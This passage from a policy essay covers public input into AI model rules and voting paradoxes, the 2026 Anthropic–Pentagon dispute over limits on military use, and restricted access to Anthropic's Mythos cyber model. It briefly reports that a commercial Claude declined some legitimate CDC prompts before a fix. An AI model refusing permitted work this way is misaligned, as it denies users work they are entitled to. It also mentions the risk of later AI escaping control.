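OpenAI returned to the same data a few months later. The participants had also rated criteria for a good answer, from −10 for something the model should avoid to 10 for something it should do. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published about 15,000 of these criteria, covering 986 requests, and tested whether they predicted which new answers people would prefer. Among 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, people preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

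The criteria show disagreement that an average would hide. When a user asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Others wanted the answer to point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version of the dataset, with at most four compatible criteria for each request. They warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

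Their scoring method also gave OpenAI's own suggestions an advantage. Each participant saw six ready-made criteria and could add more, but nobody else saw the additions. In the full dataset, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A ready-made criterion rated by 16 people therefore counted twice as much as a participant's own criterion with the same average rating, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. On Polis, by contrast, participants could vote on one another's ideas.

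Hitzig and colleagues offered the dataset as a tool for research and for checking how models behave, and did not propose amendments to the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), any employee can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one source of ideas, along with problems that staff notice, new safety policies and new products.

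### Voting on more than the rules

Both exercises were about how a finished chatbot should respond. Bachmann and colleagues propose letting people vote at each stage of a model's development, and the table shows how this could work.

| Stage | What people could decide | How they could decide it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorisation | Whether to build the system, and which tests it must pass | A yes-or-no vote, then a vote to select the tests |
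| Training data | What mix of sources to use and what to exclude | Divide the total according to people's preferences |
| Labels | How to describe disputed examples | Vote on one label, or keep the range of answers |
| Design | How to balance accuracy against energy use or ease of explanation | Vote on workable designs, or let groups veto unacceptable ones |
| Fine-tuning | Which values the model should follow | Vote for a set of principles |
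| Release | Whether the system has passed its tests | Make an explicit collective decision |
| Everyday use | Which kinds of source the model may consult | Agree on general rules in advance |

These methods would not remove the developer's influence. Bachmann and colleagues warn that a developer could cite technical requirements to dismiss the public's view of a design. Someone also has to decide whose preferences count and how much. The researchers suggest leaving such questions to a democratic council with expert advisers, but someone would have to choose that council.

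They also criticise Anthropic's exercise for offering no formal guarantees and for ignoring established results about voting. They would treat a constitution as a committee in which each seat goes to a principle. The method used to fill the seats can change the whole document. Suppose 100 people must choose ten principles. Sixty of them support ten principles about free expression, and the other 40 support ten about preventing harm. In each camp, 55% also support ten bland principles.

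Counting votes would select all ten principles about free expression, because each has 60 supporters. Anthropic's group score would select the ten bland ones, since neither camp supports the other's list. A proportional method would select six about free expression and four about preventing harm. This gives the minority some influence, but the model's principles may then conflict.

### Three options and no clear winner

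Voting on one statement at a time avoids another difficulty, which arises when people rank three or more options. Suppose 100 people must decide how a model should handle questions about drug doses. It could answer everyone, answer only verified health professionals, or refer everyone to a doctor.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | Answer everyone | Answer professionals | Refer to a doctor |
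| 35 | Answer professionals | Refer to a doctor | Answer everyone |
| 25 | Refer to a doctor | Answer everyone | Answer professionals |

The last 25 people would rather the model gave no doses, but if it does, they don't want users to have to prove who they are.

People prefer answering everyone over answering only professionals by 65 votes to 35. They prefer answering only professionals over referring users to a doctor by 75 to 25. But they prefer referring users to a doctor over answering everyone by 60 to 40. Whichever option the group picks, a majority would rather have one of the others. The French mathematician Condorcet described cycles like this in 1785.

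The result therefore depends on how the organisers count. If they count only first choices, answering everyone wins with 40 votes. If they average each option's position in the rankings, as Hitzig and colleagues did to get a single ranking for the crowd, answering professionals wins with an average of 1.90, against 1.95 for answering everyone and 2.15 for referring users to a doctor. If they hold a first vote between answering everyone and answering professionals, answering everyone wins, but it then loses a second vote to referring users to a doctor.

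A chair who knew everyone's preferences could choose any winner just by setting the order of the votes, even if all 100 people voted freely.

No counting method avoids such problems entirely. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can satisfy a few modest conditions at once unless it lets one person decide everything. Some methods still suit a given purpose better than others. The organisers can also fix the method before they see any votes, so that nobody can choose it for the result it produces. The members of an international body would also have to decide how many votes each state gets.

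### Advice and the right to decide

Participants in both exercises gave advice that neither company had promised to follow, and they could not block a rule or overturn the company's decision. A participant in OpenAI's exercise who wanted the model to write erotica could find out that many others agreed and that OpenAI had postponed the change, but could not appeal the decision.

Advice can still have an effect because both companies published their data, so outsiders can see where a company departed from the public's view and ask why. CIP and Anthropic also listed many of their own judgement calls, which few developers do. But a company that finds the scrutiny embarrassing can publish less next time or stop running these exercises.

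Facebook went further from 2009, when it began letting users vote on changes to its rules and promised to treat the result as binding if more than 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 it proposed several changes, including an end to the votes. About 88% of voters opposed them, but fewer than 700,000 of about a billion users had voted, and the rule required some 300 million. Facebook made the changes and abolished the votes. The turnout rule had made the users' right to decide almost impossible to use, and the company could withdraw that right.

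An AI developer could make a more usable promise by setting the voting method in advance, committing to adopt any principle that passed, and allowing exceptions only if a body outside management published its reasons. At OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee might take that role, since it can already order changes to a model. The company would also have to put the promise in its charter or another document that management couldn't amend on its own.

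A good argument against making exercises like these two binding is that a thousand people clicking through statements or ranking answers have little chance to hear evidence, question experts or change their minds. OpenAI says that more consequential changes need more deliberation and expert input. In Ireland, by contrast, an advisory assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens and a chair spent five weekends considering abortion law in 2016 and 2017 and recommended a change. The government then put the decision to voters in a 2018 referendum, and 66% voted for change.

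### How far Americans trust the companies

In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for a project called the Anthropic Public Record. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, according to the results Anthropic (2026) published in June.

Other institutions did only a little better, apart from independent experts.

| Institution | Americans who trust it to decide about AI |
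| --- | --- |
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

The 15% is a share of all respondents, including those who answered "don't know" or skipped the question, so the other 85% cannot all be counted as distrusting the companies. But the sample was very large, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to understate people's trust in companies like itself.

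The survey offers limited support for moving decisions from companies to governments. About 71% of respondents wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make the decisions. People may want the government to check the companies without taking over their role. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI serves humanity, 47% put legal liability for harm among their top three choices and 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power. Both would let outsiders hold a company to account without running it. Anthropic published no figure for how many people would trust a panel of ordinary citizens.

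### Nobody asked whether to build it

Neither company asked the public whether it should build the system, or a more capable one after it. Anthropic invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", taking for granted that the chatbot would exist and belong to Anthropic. OpenAI's participants chose among four answers from a model, but could not choose to have no model.

This omission matters most to those who, like Lazar and Pascal, think the public should decide whether anyone builds AGI at all. People might approve every principle in a constitution and still object to the system's effects on their jobs, its use of electricity or the risk that later versions escape control. Consultation can even weaken their position if the company then calls its product democratic. Bachmann and colleagues put authorisation first because stakeholders may consider any use of AI in a given setting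 harmful or unethical.

The companies have replied in part. When Anthropic published the survey, it wrote, "The direction AI takes should not be set only by the companies building it," and said companies can better meet people's hopes and concerns if they measure them more clearly. It has also proposed that governments have the authority to block or recall dangerous AI systems. OpenAI says it is investing in public feedback to help "keep humanity in control of how AI is used". A company can learn what people want from surveys and feedback, but it remains free to proceed anyway. The power to block dangerous systems would give governments a real right to decide, but they could use it only after someone had judged a system dangerous.

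Anthropic has a stronger argument for building powerful AI without asking the public first. It has long maintained that such AI is probably coming whatever Anthropic does, and that it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders than to let others lead. If this is right, a public vote that stopped only Anthropic might make everyone less safe.

But the argument concerns what one company should do while the others carry on, and it isn't a reason to stop the public from deciding for all of them together. In Anthropic's survey, 27% of respondents put slowing AI development for safety among their top three choices. A national legislature could slow or stop every developer in its territory at once, which would remove the worry about domestic rivals. But its decision would not bind developers abroad, and people in other countries would have no vote on it.

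## Who sets the limits on military use: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Governments also use AI models on terms that developers write. In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its last two limits on military use. Anthropic refused, and the Trump administration tried to shut the company out of all federal work. Two federal courts have since disagreed about how far the administration could go.

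The most detailed public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on 27 August 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms for Claude Gov, a version for national security users, let them analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person approving each strike.

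### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous attacks and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models might resolve the reliability problem, but they would strengthen his objection to surveillance.

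On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to fill defence orders. This second threat treated Anthropic as essential to the armed forces, although the first treated it as a danger to them.

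Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In its March ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) wrote that under these measures, for example, the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude could not have been a defence contractor. The formal designation, the first given to an American company, followed on 3 March.

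### What rival developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had just accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work. On the night of 27 February OpenAI announced its own agreement. OpenAI said the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes, but not for mass domestic surveillance, and not to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, so the limit on weapons was weaker than Anthropic's. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". In May the Pentagon announced agreements for lawful use on classified networks with several more companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

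Anthropic's refusal therefore mainly affected which companies supplied the Pentagon. It could have prevented a military use only if every other capable supplier had refused, or if Claude had been so much better than its rivals that the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. A 2010 law covers the Pentagon's national security systems. Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026) explains that a 2018 law lets an excluded company petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days. Anthropic filed a case under each law on 9 March.

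In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in August. The Pentagon had first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. Its lawyers later dropped that argument because Anthropic cannot access a model once it runs on the Pentagon's systems. They argued instead that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic's future models, and cited the company's hostile statements in the press. Lin found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had not given it a chance to respond first. She also held that the 2010 law concerned covert sabotage, not a supplier openly insisting on its contract terms.

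The Pentagon's conduct weakened its case. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the risk assessment, was also negotiating with Anthropic. The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, according to news reports that Lin cited, other agencies had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's new restricted model.

The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the military. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military supplies in wartime (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On 25 September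 the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (quoted in Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026) and held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

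As of the start of December, the two rulings allow the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on those systems. The Pentagon cannot stop those contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and other agencies cannot carry out Trump's ban.

### The levers and who can review them

| Lever | Who holds it | What it can do | Who outside can review it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
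| Contract terms | Both sides, since either can refuse to sign | Forbid a use | Courts, if one side sues |
| Trained refusals | Developer | Make the model decline a request | Nobody, as a rule, though the customer can test the model |
| Ending supply | Developer | Withhold the next model | Courts, under the contract |
| Choosing another supplier | Pentagon | End the developer's military sales | Courts under procurement law, and Congress through the budget |
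| Supply chain designation | Secretary of War | Exclude a company from military systems, including as a subcontractor | Courts, and congressional committees that must receive notice |
| Defense Production Act | President | Require a company to fill defence orders | Courts to some extent, and Congress when it renews the Act |

Anthropic's contract terms gave the company little control over military use because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

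A trained refusal takes effect at the moment of use, without anyone having to detect a breach of contract. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude declined some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, but the case shows why a general might worry more about a model's training than about the contract. Nobody can yet read a model's weights the way a judge reads a contract and list everything the model will refuse to do.

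The government threatened to use the Defense Production Act but did not, so no court decided whether the Act could force a company to drop its terms or retrain a model. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the designation as the more dramatic choice.

### The case for the elected government

The constitution gives command of the armed forces to an elected president, and Amodei was not elected. If the law permits an operation, a supplier's terms of service should not forbid it. Many people may like Anthropic's two limits, but the same power would let another company forbid the use of its AI to defend Taiwan because its chief executive disliked the policy. Only a handful of companies can build the best models, so a few refusals could block national policy. Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

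The Pentagon also has to know that its tools will work. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. During a missile attack, there might be no time for a phone call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military faces too much uncertainty when the supplier of a vital system reserves control over lawful uses. According to the Lawfare analysis, the designation had serious legal problems, but Claude did raise "vendor reliability issues" for the government.

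These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but much weaker reasons to punish a company that wants to leave. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another model. Lin's ruling still lets the Pentagon choose its supplier, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stressed.

### The case for refusing

A supplier that refuses a military use doesn't control the military, because the government can still buy elsewhere, build its own system or ask Congress for a law that compels the supplier. The supplier may also know best what its product can't do, as when an engine maker refuses to certify an engine for a certain aircraft.

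"Lawful" is also a looser limit than it sounds. In national security, the executive branch often interprets the law for itself, in secret, and new technology can greatly expand what an old law permits in practice. American agencies already buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that existing law does not adequately protect people once the government applies AI to this data.

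If an analyst needs an hour to review one person's records, covering all 340 million Americans once a year would take about 170,000 full-time analysts, so no agency would try it. In one Pentagon programme for analysing video, 20 people using AI did work that had previously required 2,000. With the same hundredfold gain, 1,700 analysts could cover the whole country without any change in the law.

That figure comes from Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture on how AI could enlarge presidential power. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic. He argues that practical limits have restrained presidents more than the constitution has, and that AI could remove those limits in five ways:

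- Constant AI-enabled attacks could keep the country in a permanent emergency. More than 40 national emergencies are already in force, and courts usually defer to a president who invokes one.
- Agencies could detect and punish every violation of laws that Congress wrote on the assumption that officials would overlook minor cases.
- A president could flood the public with personalised messages, since the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech.
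- Secrecy could hide military AI systems that even their designers can't fully explain, and those systems might act before Congress hears of a crisis.
- A model trained on the president's statements could check the work of nearly three million federal employees against the president's wishes.

The last of these gives the others more force, because officials would find it harder to resist orders quietly. Rozenshtein's example is the Department of Government Efficiency, which in 2025 used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them the chance to resign. Meta could not refuse this use because it had published the model's weights. Rozenshtein presents screening for loyalty as a possible next step, not as something that has been reported.

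Much of this is prediction, and Kapoor and colleagues would expect budgets, procurement and training to slow it down. But Rozenshtein's argument counts against Hegseth's claim that "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" would determine the destiny of the armed forces. The constitution also gives Congress the power to declare war, fund the forces and make rules for them, and Congress had not voted to permit either use that Anthropic refused. The 2010 law required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. According to Lin, he sent six identical letters that did not discuss any milder measures. An election every four years gives voters little control over surveillance that they and most of their representatives never hear about.

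### Limits that Congress sets

Congress could pass a law that sets the same rules for every supplier on both disputed uses. It could decide whether a person must approve each target, and whether combining purchased data on millions of Americans counts as mass surveillance. Limits on military use would then depend less on a chief executive's conscience, and a rival could not win a contract by accepting looser terms. The law would also have to cover models that the government builds or downloads, because no supplier can refuse to provide those. It would probably do less for people abroad, who are the most likely targets of autonomous weapons, because they cannot vote for Congress. Anthropic's surveillance limit did not cover them either.

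Legislators would also need to see how officials use the systems. Claude Gov already records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores. Congress could require the Pentagon to preserve such records and show them to an inspector with security clearance who reports to the relevant committees. Rozenshtein suggests creating an independent inspector general for AI, giving Congress more technical staff, and requiring agencies to get Congress's authorisation before they deploy highly capable systems. He admits that agencies can win over their inspectors and classify the evidence, and that a person who has to approve a machine's decisions may approve them all.

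Courts can act only when someone brings a case. Anthropic could sue because the government had penalised it, and the judges ruled on the penalty, not on whether the military could lawfully use AI in the two ways Anthropic had refused. People under surveillance seldom know about it, so they can seldom sue. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the government was monitoring them. Congress could instead require officials to get a judge's approval in advance, as it did for foreign-intelligence wiretaps in 1978, and provide for lawyers with security clearance to argue against the request.

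A president could veto such legislation, and Rozenshtein finds it very hard to imagine Congress reaching the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. The annual defence bill may offer the best chance, because the armed forces rely on it and both parties usually support it. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him nine days later.

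## Who may use a restricted model: Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Six weeks after refusing the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic announced a model that it would not sell to the public. Claude Mythos Preview could find flaws in software and write programs to exploit them better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic chose about 50 organisations to use the model for defence in a programme called Project Glasswing. This was a restricted release, meaning that only users approved by the developer or a government can use the model.

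According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch statement of 7 April, Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine that ran it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Attackers can exploit the same flaws that defenders want to repair, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably stop attackers from using the model while still helping defenders.

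Some specialists doubted that the model was so exceptional. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reported that Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, had got eight much smaller models to detect one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. But Fort's team showed the models the relevant code, which made the task far easier than searching a whole operating system. Anthropic also reported that Mythos had written many exploits with no human guidance. Attackers need exploits, so this was a good reason for caution even if weaker models could detect some of the same flaws.

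### From 50 organisations to 200

Anthropic named 11 partners: the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, and seven large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Amazon and Google are also large shareholders in Anthropic. An impartial body might well have picked them anyway, because so much of the world runs on their software, but Anthropic had published no detailed criteria that anyone could use to check the list.

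By the end of April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of about 120. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic's Mythos Expansion* reported that the Trump administration objected because officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more users without degrading the service for the government. The Next Web reported that the government's users included the National Security Agency, which collects foreign intelligence.

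The fear of misuse had some basis, since a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos on the day it was announced. The objection about computing power was really about who should get priority. A hospital that wanted to check its systems would have competed for the same machines as an intelligence agency, and the White House supported only the agency.

Five weeks later Anthropic expanded access well beyond the plan that officials had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the American government for several weeks beforehand, but did not say what had changed officials' minds.

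The new members included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Giving access to such suppliers is a sensible way to protect many people through few users, but it favours large suppliers. If the invented country of 20 million people lost every public computer system it had, the number of people affected would still be far below 100 million.

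### ENISA waits five months

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was not among the first 50. It helps the 27 member states prepare for and respond to attacks, but it does not maintain software that the rest of the world depends on.

The European Commission pressed Anthropic for access from the spring. On 6 May a committee of the European Parliament discussed Mythos with officials from ENISA and the Commission. Anthropic declined to attend, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). By 11 May the Commission had met with the company four or five times and still had no access, while leading American banks were already using the model (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*).

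Outsiders could not tell whether the White House or Anthropic was keeping the Europeans out. The White House was then resisting any expansion of access, and Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not claim strategic autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see". Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic might simply want the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy. Law said Britain's AI Security Institute had a proven record of testing models, while the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity". The two explanations call for different remedies, since a right to appeal Anthropic's decisions would not have helped ENISA if the White House was blocking access.

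In late May Anthropic offered ENISA access. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the talks then turned to how the European side would keep the model secure. While the talks continued, European companies got access before the agency did. The June expansion included organisations in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden, according to a Financial Times report cited in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Later in June the American government made Anthropic withdraw the successor model, Mythos 5. Two weeks later it allowed some access again, but only for approved American organisations.

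By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that selected partners had received the model three months earlier. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA could use it only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Techzine's source said that the British institute had not received 5.1 either, so a good record as a tester did not guarantee access to the latest version.

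The wait probably harmed Europe less than the angrier politicians suggested. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, European users get the fix too. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the 6 May hearing that the new models did not mean "doomsday" and that companies were already successfully patching their software with weaker ones.

But nobody in Glasswing was going to check a hospital records system that a single European country had commissioned for itself. An example from the consultancy Booz Allen suggests what the system's owner was missing. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) reports that one Booz Allen analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in twelve days. Booz Allen says the review would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

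### OpenAI lets in thousands

OpenAI chose to give access to a larger group. In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme meant for thousands of vetted defenders. The Next Web described the model as less capable than Mythos at finding flaws. OpenAI later gave approved users a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions, to help them find bugs, study malware and understand how attacks work.

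In May, while the Commission was still waiting for Mythos, OpenAI offered its latest cyber model to EU authorities, businesses and governments. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said that AI labs "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". That argument suited OpenAI, since its main rival was refusing to give the Commission access. By September ENISA was testing both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

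Giving more organisations access protects more systems but also creates more chances of a leak. If each approved organisation had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting the model reach an attacker, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200, and 95% with 3,000. If better vetting cut each organisation's chance to 1 in 100,000, the chance with 3,000 organisations would fall to about 3%. A leak of a weaker model would also do less damage. OpenAI's wider scheme and Anthropic's narrow one may therefore both have been reasonable for the models they covered.

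OpenAI's scheme shared access more widely, but OpenAI still decided who qualified. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Security companies need good tools to win customers, so a developer that admits one and refuses another can affect which survives. Axios also pointed out that selective access lets both developers sell their most dangerous capabilities while keeping control of them.

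### The terms for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has since replaced its private list with an application process. On 6 October it announced a Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, and moved the Glasswing members into the highest. Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, is available to security teams on the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Life scientists can apply through a separate programme.

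| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

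All applicants must prove their identity and describe their work. Applicants for the upper two tiers also need background checks on staff, tightly controlled devices and evidence of experience. A small testing firm, for example, can show that it has existed for a year, has two certified testers and has recently worked for a client. Meeting the criteria does not guarantee approval. By default the program covers only an organisation's own systems, so a security firm needs separate permission to use Mythos for its clients.

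The price starts at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Glasswing members were due to pay $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out, so the price has fallen by about two-thirds.

Some of the other terms would worry a foreign government more than the price. Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days by default, so it could hold a record of every weakness a security agency had found in its own ministries. Anthropic also reviews each application for Specialized Access with the American government. A European grid operator that wanted to run the riskiest tests on its own control systems would therefore need a foreign company's approval, and a foreign state would help to decide.

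American agencies can get access more easily. Since 30 November, approved security teams in the American public sector have been able to use Mythos 5.2 in a part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate.

Organizations can also benefit from Mythos without having access to it. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a separate product. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot send the model their own requests, which gives an attacker much less opportunity to misuse it. This may be enough for a company that only wants its software fixed, but it does not help a government that is unwilling to show its code to an American company.

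### Should a company choose who can defend themselves?

By choosing the members of Glasswing, Anthropic decided which organisations could look for their own weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool. Governments usually make such choices, and voters or courts can hold them to account. Anthropic answered to its board, and an organisation it passed over had nobody to complain to. Sandro Gozi, another member of the European Parliament, told Schaefer that Europe could not depend on private companies, or on decisions made outside Europe, to understand its own vulnerabilities.

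Some of these choices are political, even if the criteria look technical. If two factions both claim to govern a country, giving Mythos to one faction's cyber agency could help that faction win, while giving it to neither leaves the stronger attacker with the advantage. Anthropic, an American company, may also think first of the businesses it knows. Most of the partners it named in April were American technology companies.

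Anthropic's best reply is that it had very little time. It expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. Months of international negotiation over a fair list would have used up the time when the list was useful. Selling the model to everyone in April would have been worse, because defenders have to find and repair every flaw and an attacker needs only one that they missed. Between April and July, some of the organisations with early access reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities.

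In October, though, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It had said in June that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws, rather than finding them. Another hundred organisations searching for flaws in shared software might therefore have added little. But where only a system's owner could check it, excluding that owner still meant that the work could not start.

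The need for speed justifies the list of 7 April much better than it justifies the six months Anthropic then took to publish criteria for applying to use Mythos. Letting the White House choose would not have made the choice impartial either, since the administration was itself a customer and argued partly for its own priority for access.

### Criteria, appeals and an outside body

The new program already provides part of an access right. Applicants can see what evidence they need, and those who qualify for a lower tier get it while they wait for a higher one. But an applicant whom Anthropic rejects can only reapply to Anthropic, after waiting seven days. Anthropic also reserves the power to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

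In a real appeal, the developer would have to give its reasons, and reviewers from outside the company with security clearance would decide within, say, ten days. The applicant should not have the model in the meantime, because an attacker could do lasting harm in ten days and a defender can usually wait that long. The developer would need the power to withdraw access first and defend its decision afterwards. These rules would not slow the developer down in an emergency, but they would make it harder to exclude someone for criticising the company or competing with it.

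Courts have occasionally forced private owners to share something their competitors could not do without. In 1912 the US Supreme Court ordered the railway companies that controlled the crossings at St Louis to admit other railways on reasonable terms. A small security firm without access to Mythos could make a similar complaint about CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which had access from the first day. It would probably lose, because American courts have become reluctant to order such sharing and OpenAI offers an alternative.

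Anthropic suggested in April that an "independent, third-party body", with members from companies and governments, might be the ideal place for this kind of large security project. It did not promise to let such a body decide who got the model, and in October it put the Glasswing members into its own program instead.

An outside body can act fast if it exists before the emergency. Since 1997 a group made up of the World Health Organization, UNICEF, the Red Cross federation and Médecins Sans Frontières has allocated emergency vaccine stocks, and it aims to decide on a complete request within about two days. AI models, unlike vaccines, can be used in attacks, so a body that allocated access to them would need much stricter checks. It would also need a law or contract that bound the developer. Its membership would matter a great deal, because if American officials could block any decision, ENISA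 would be in roughly the same position as in May.

### What Europe is planning

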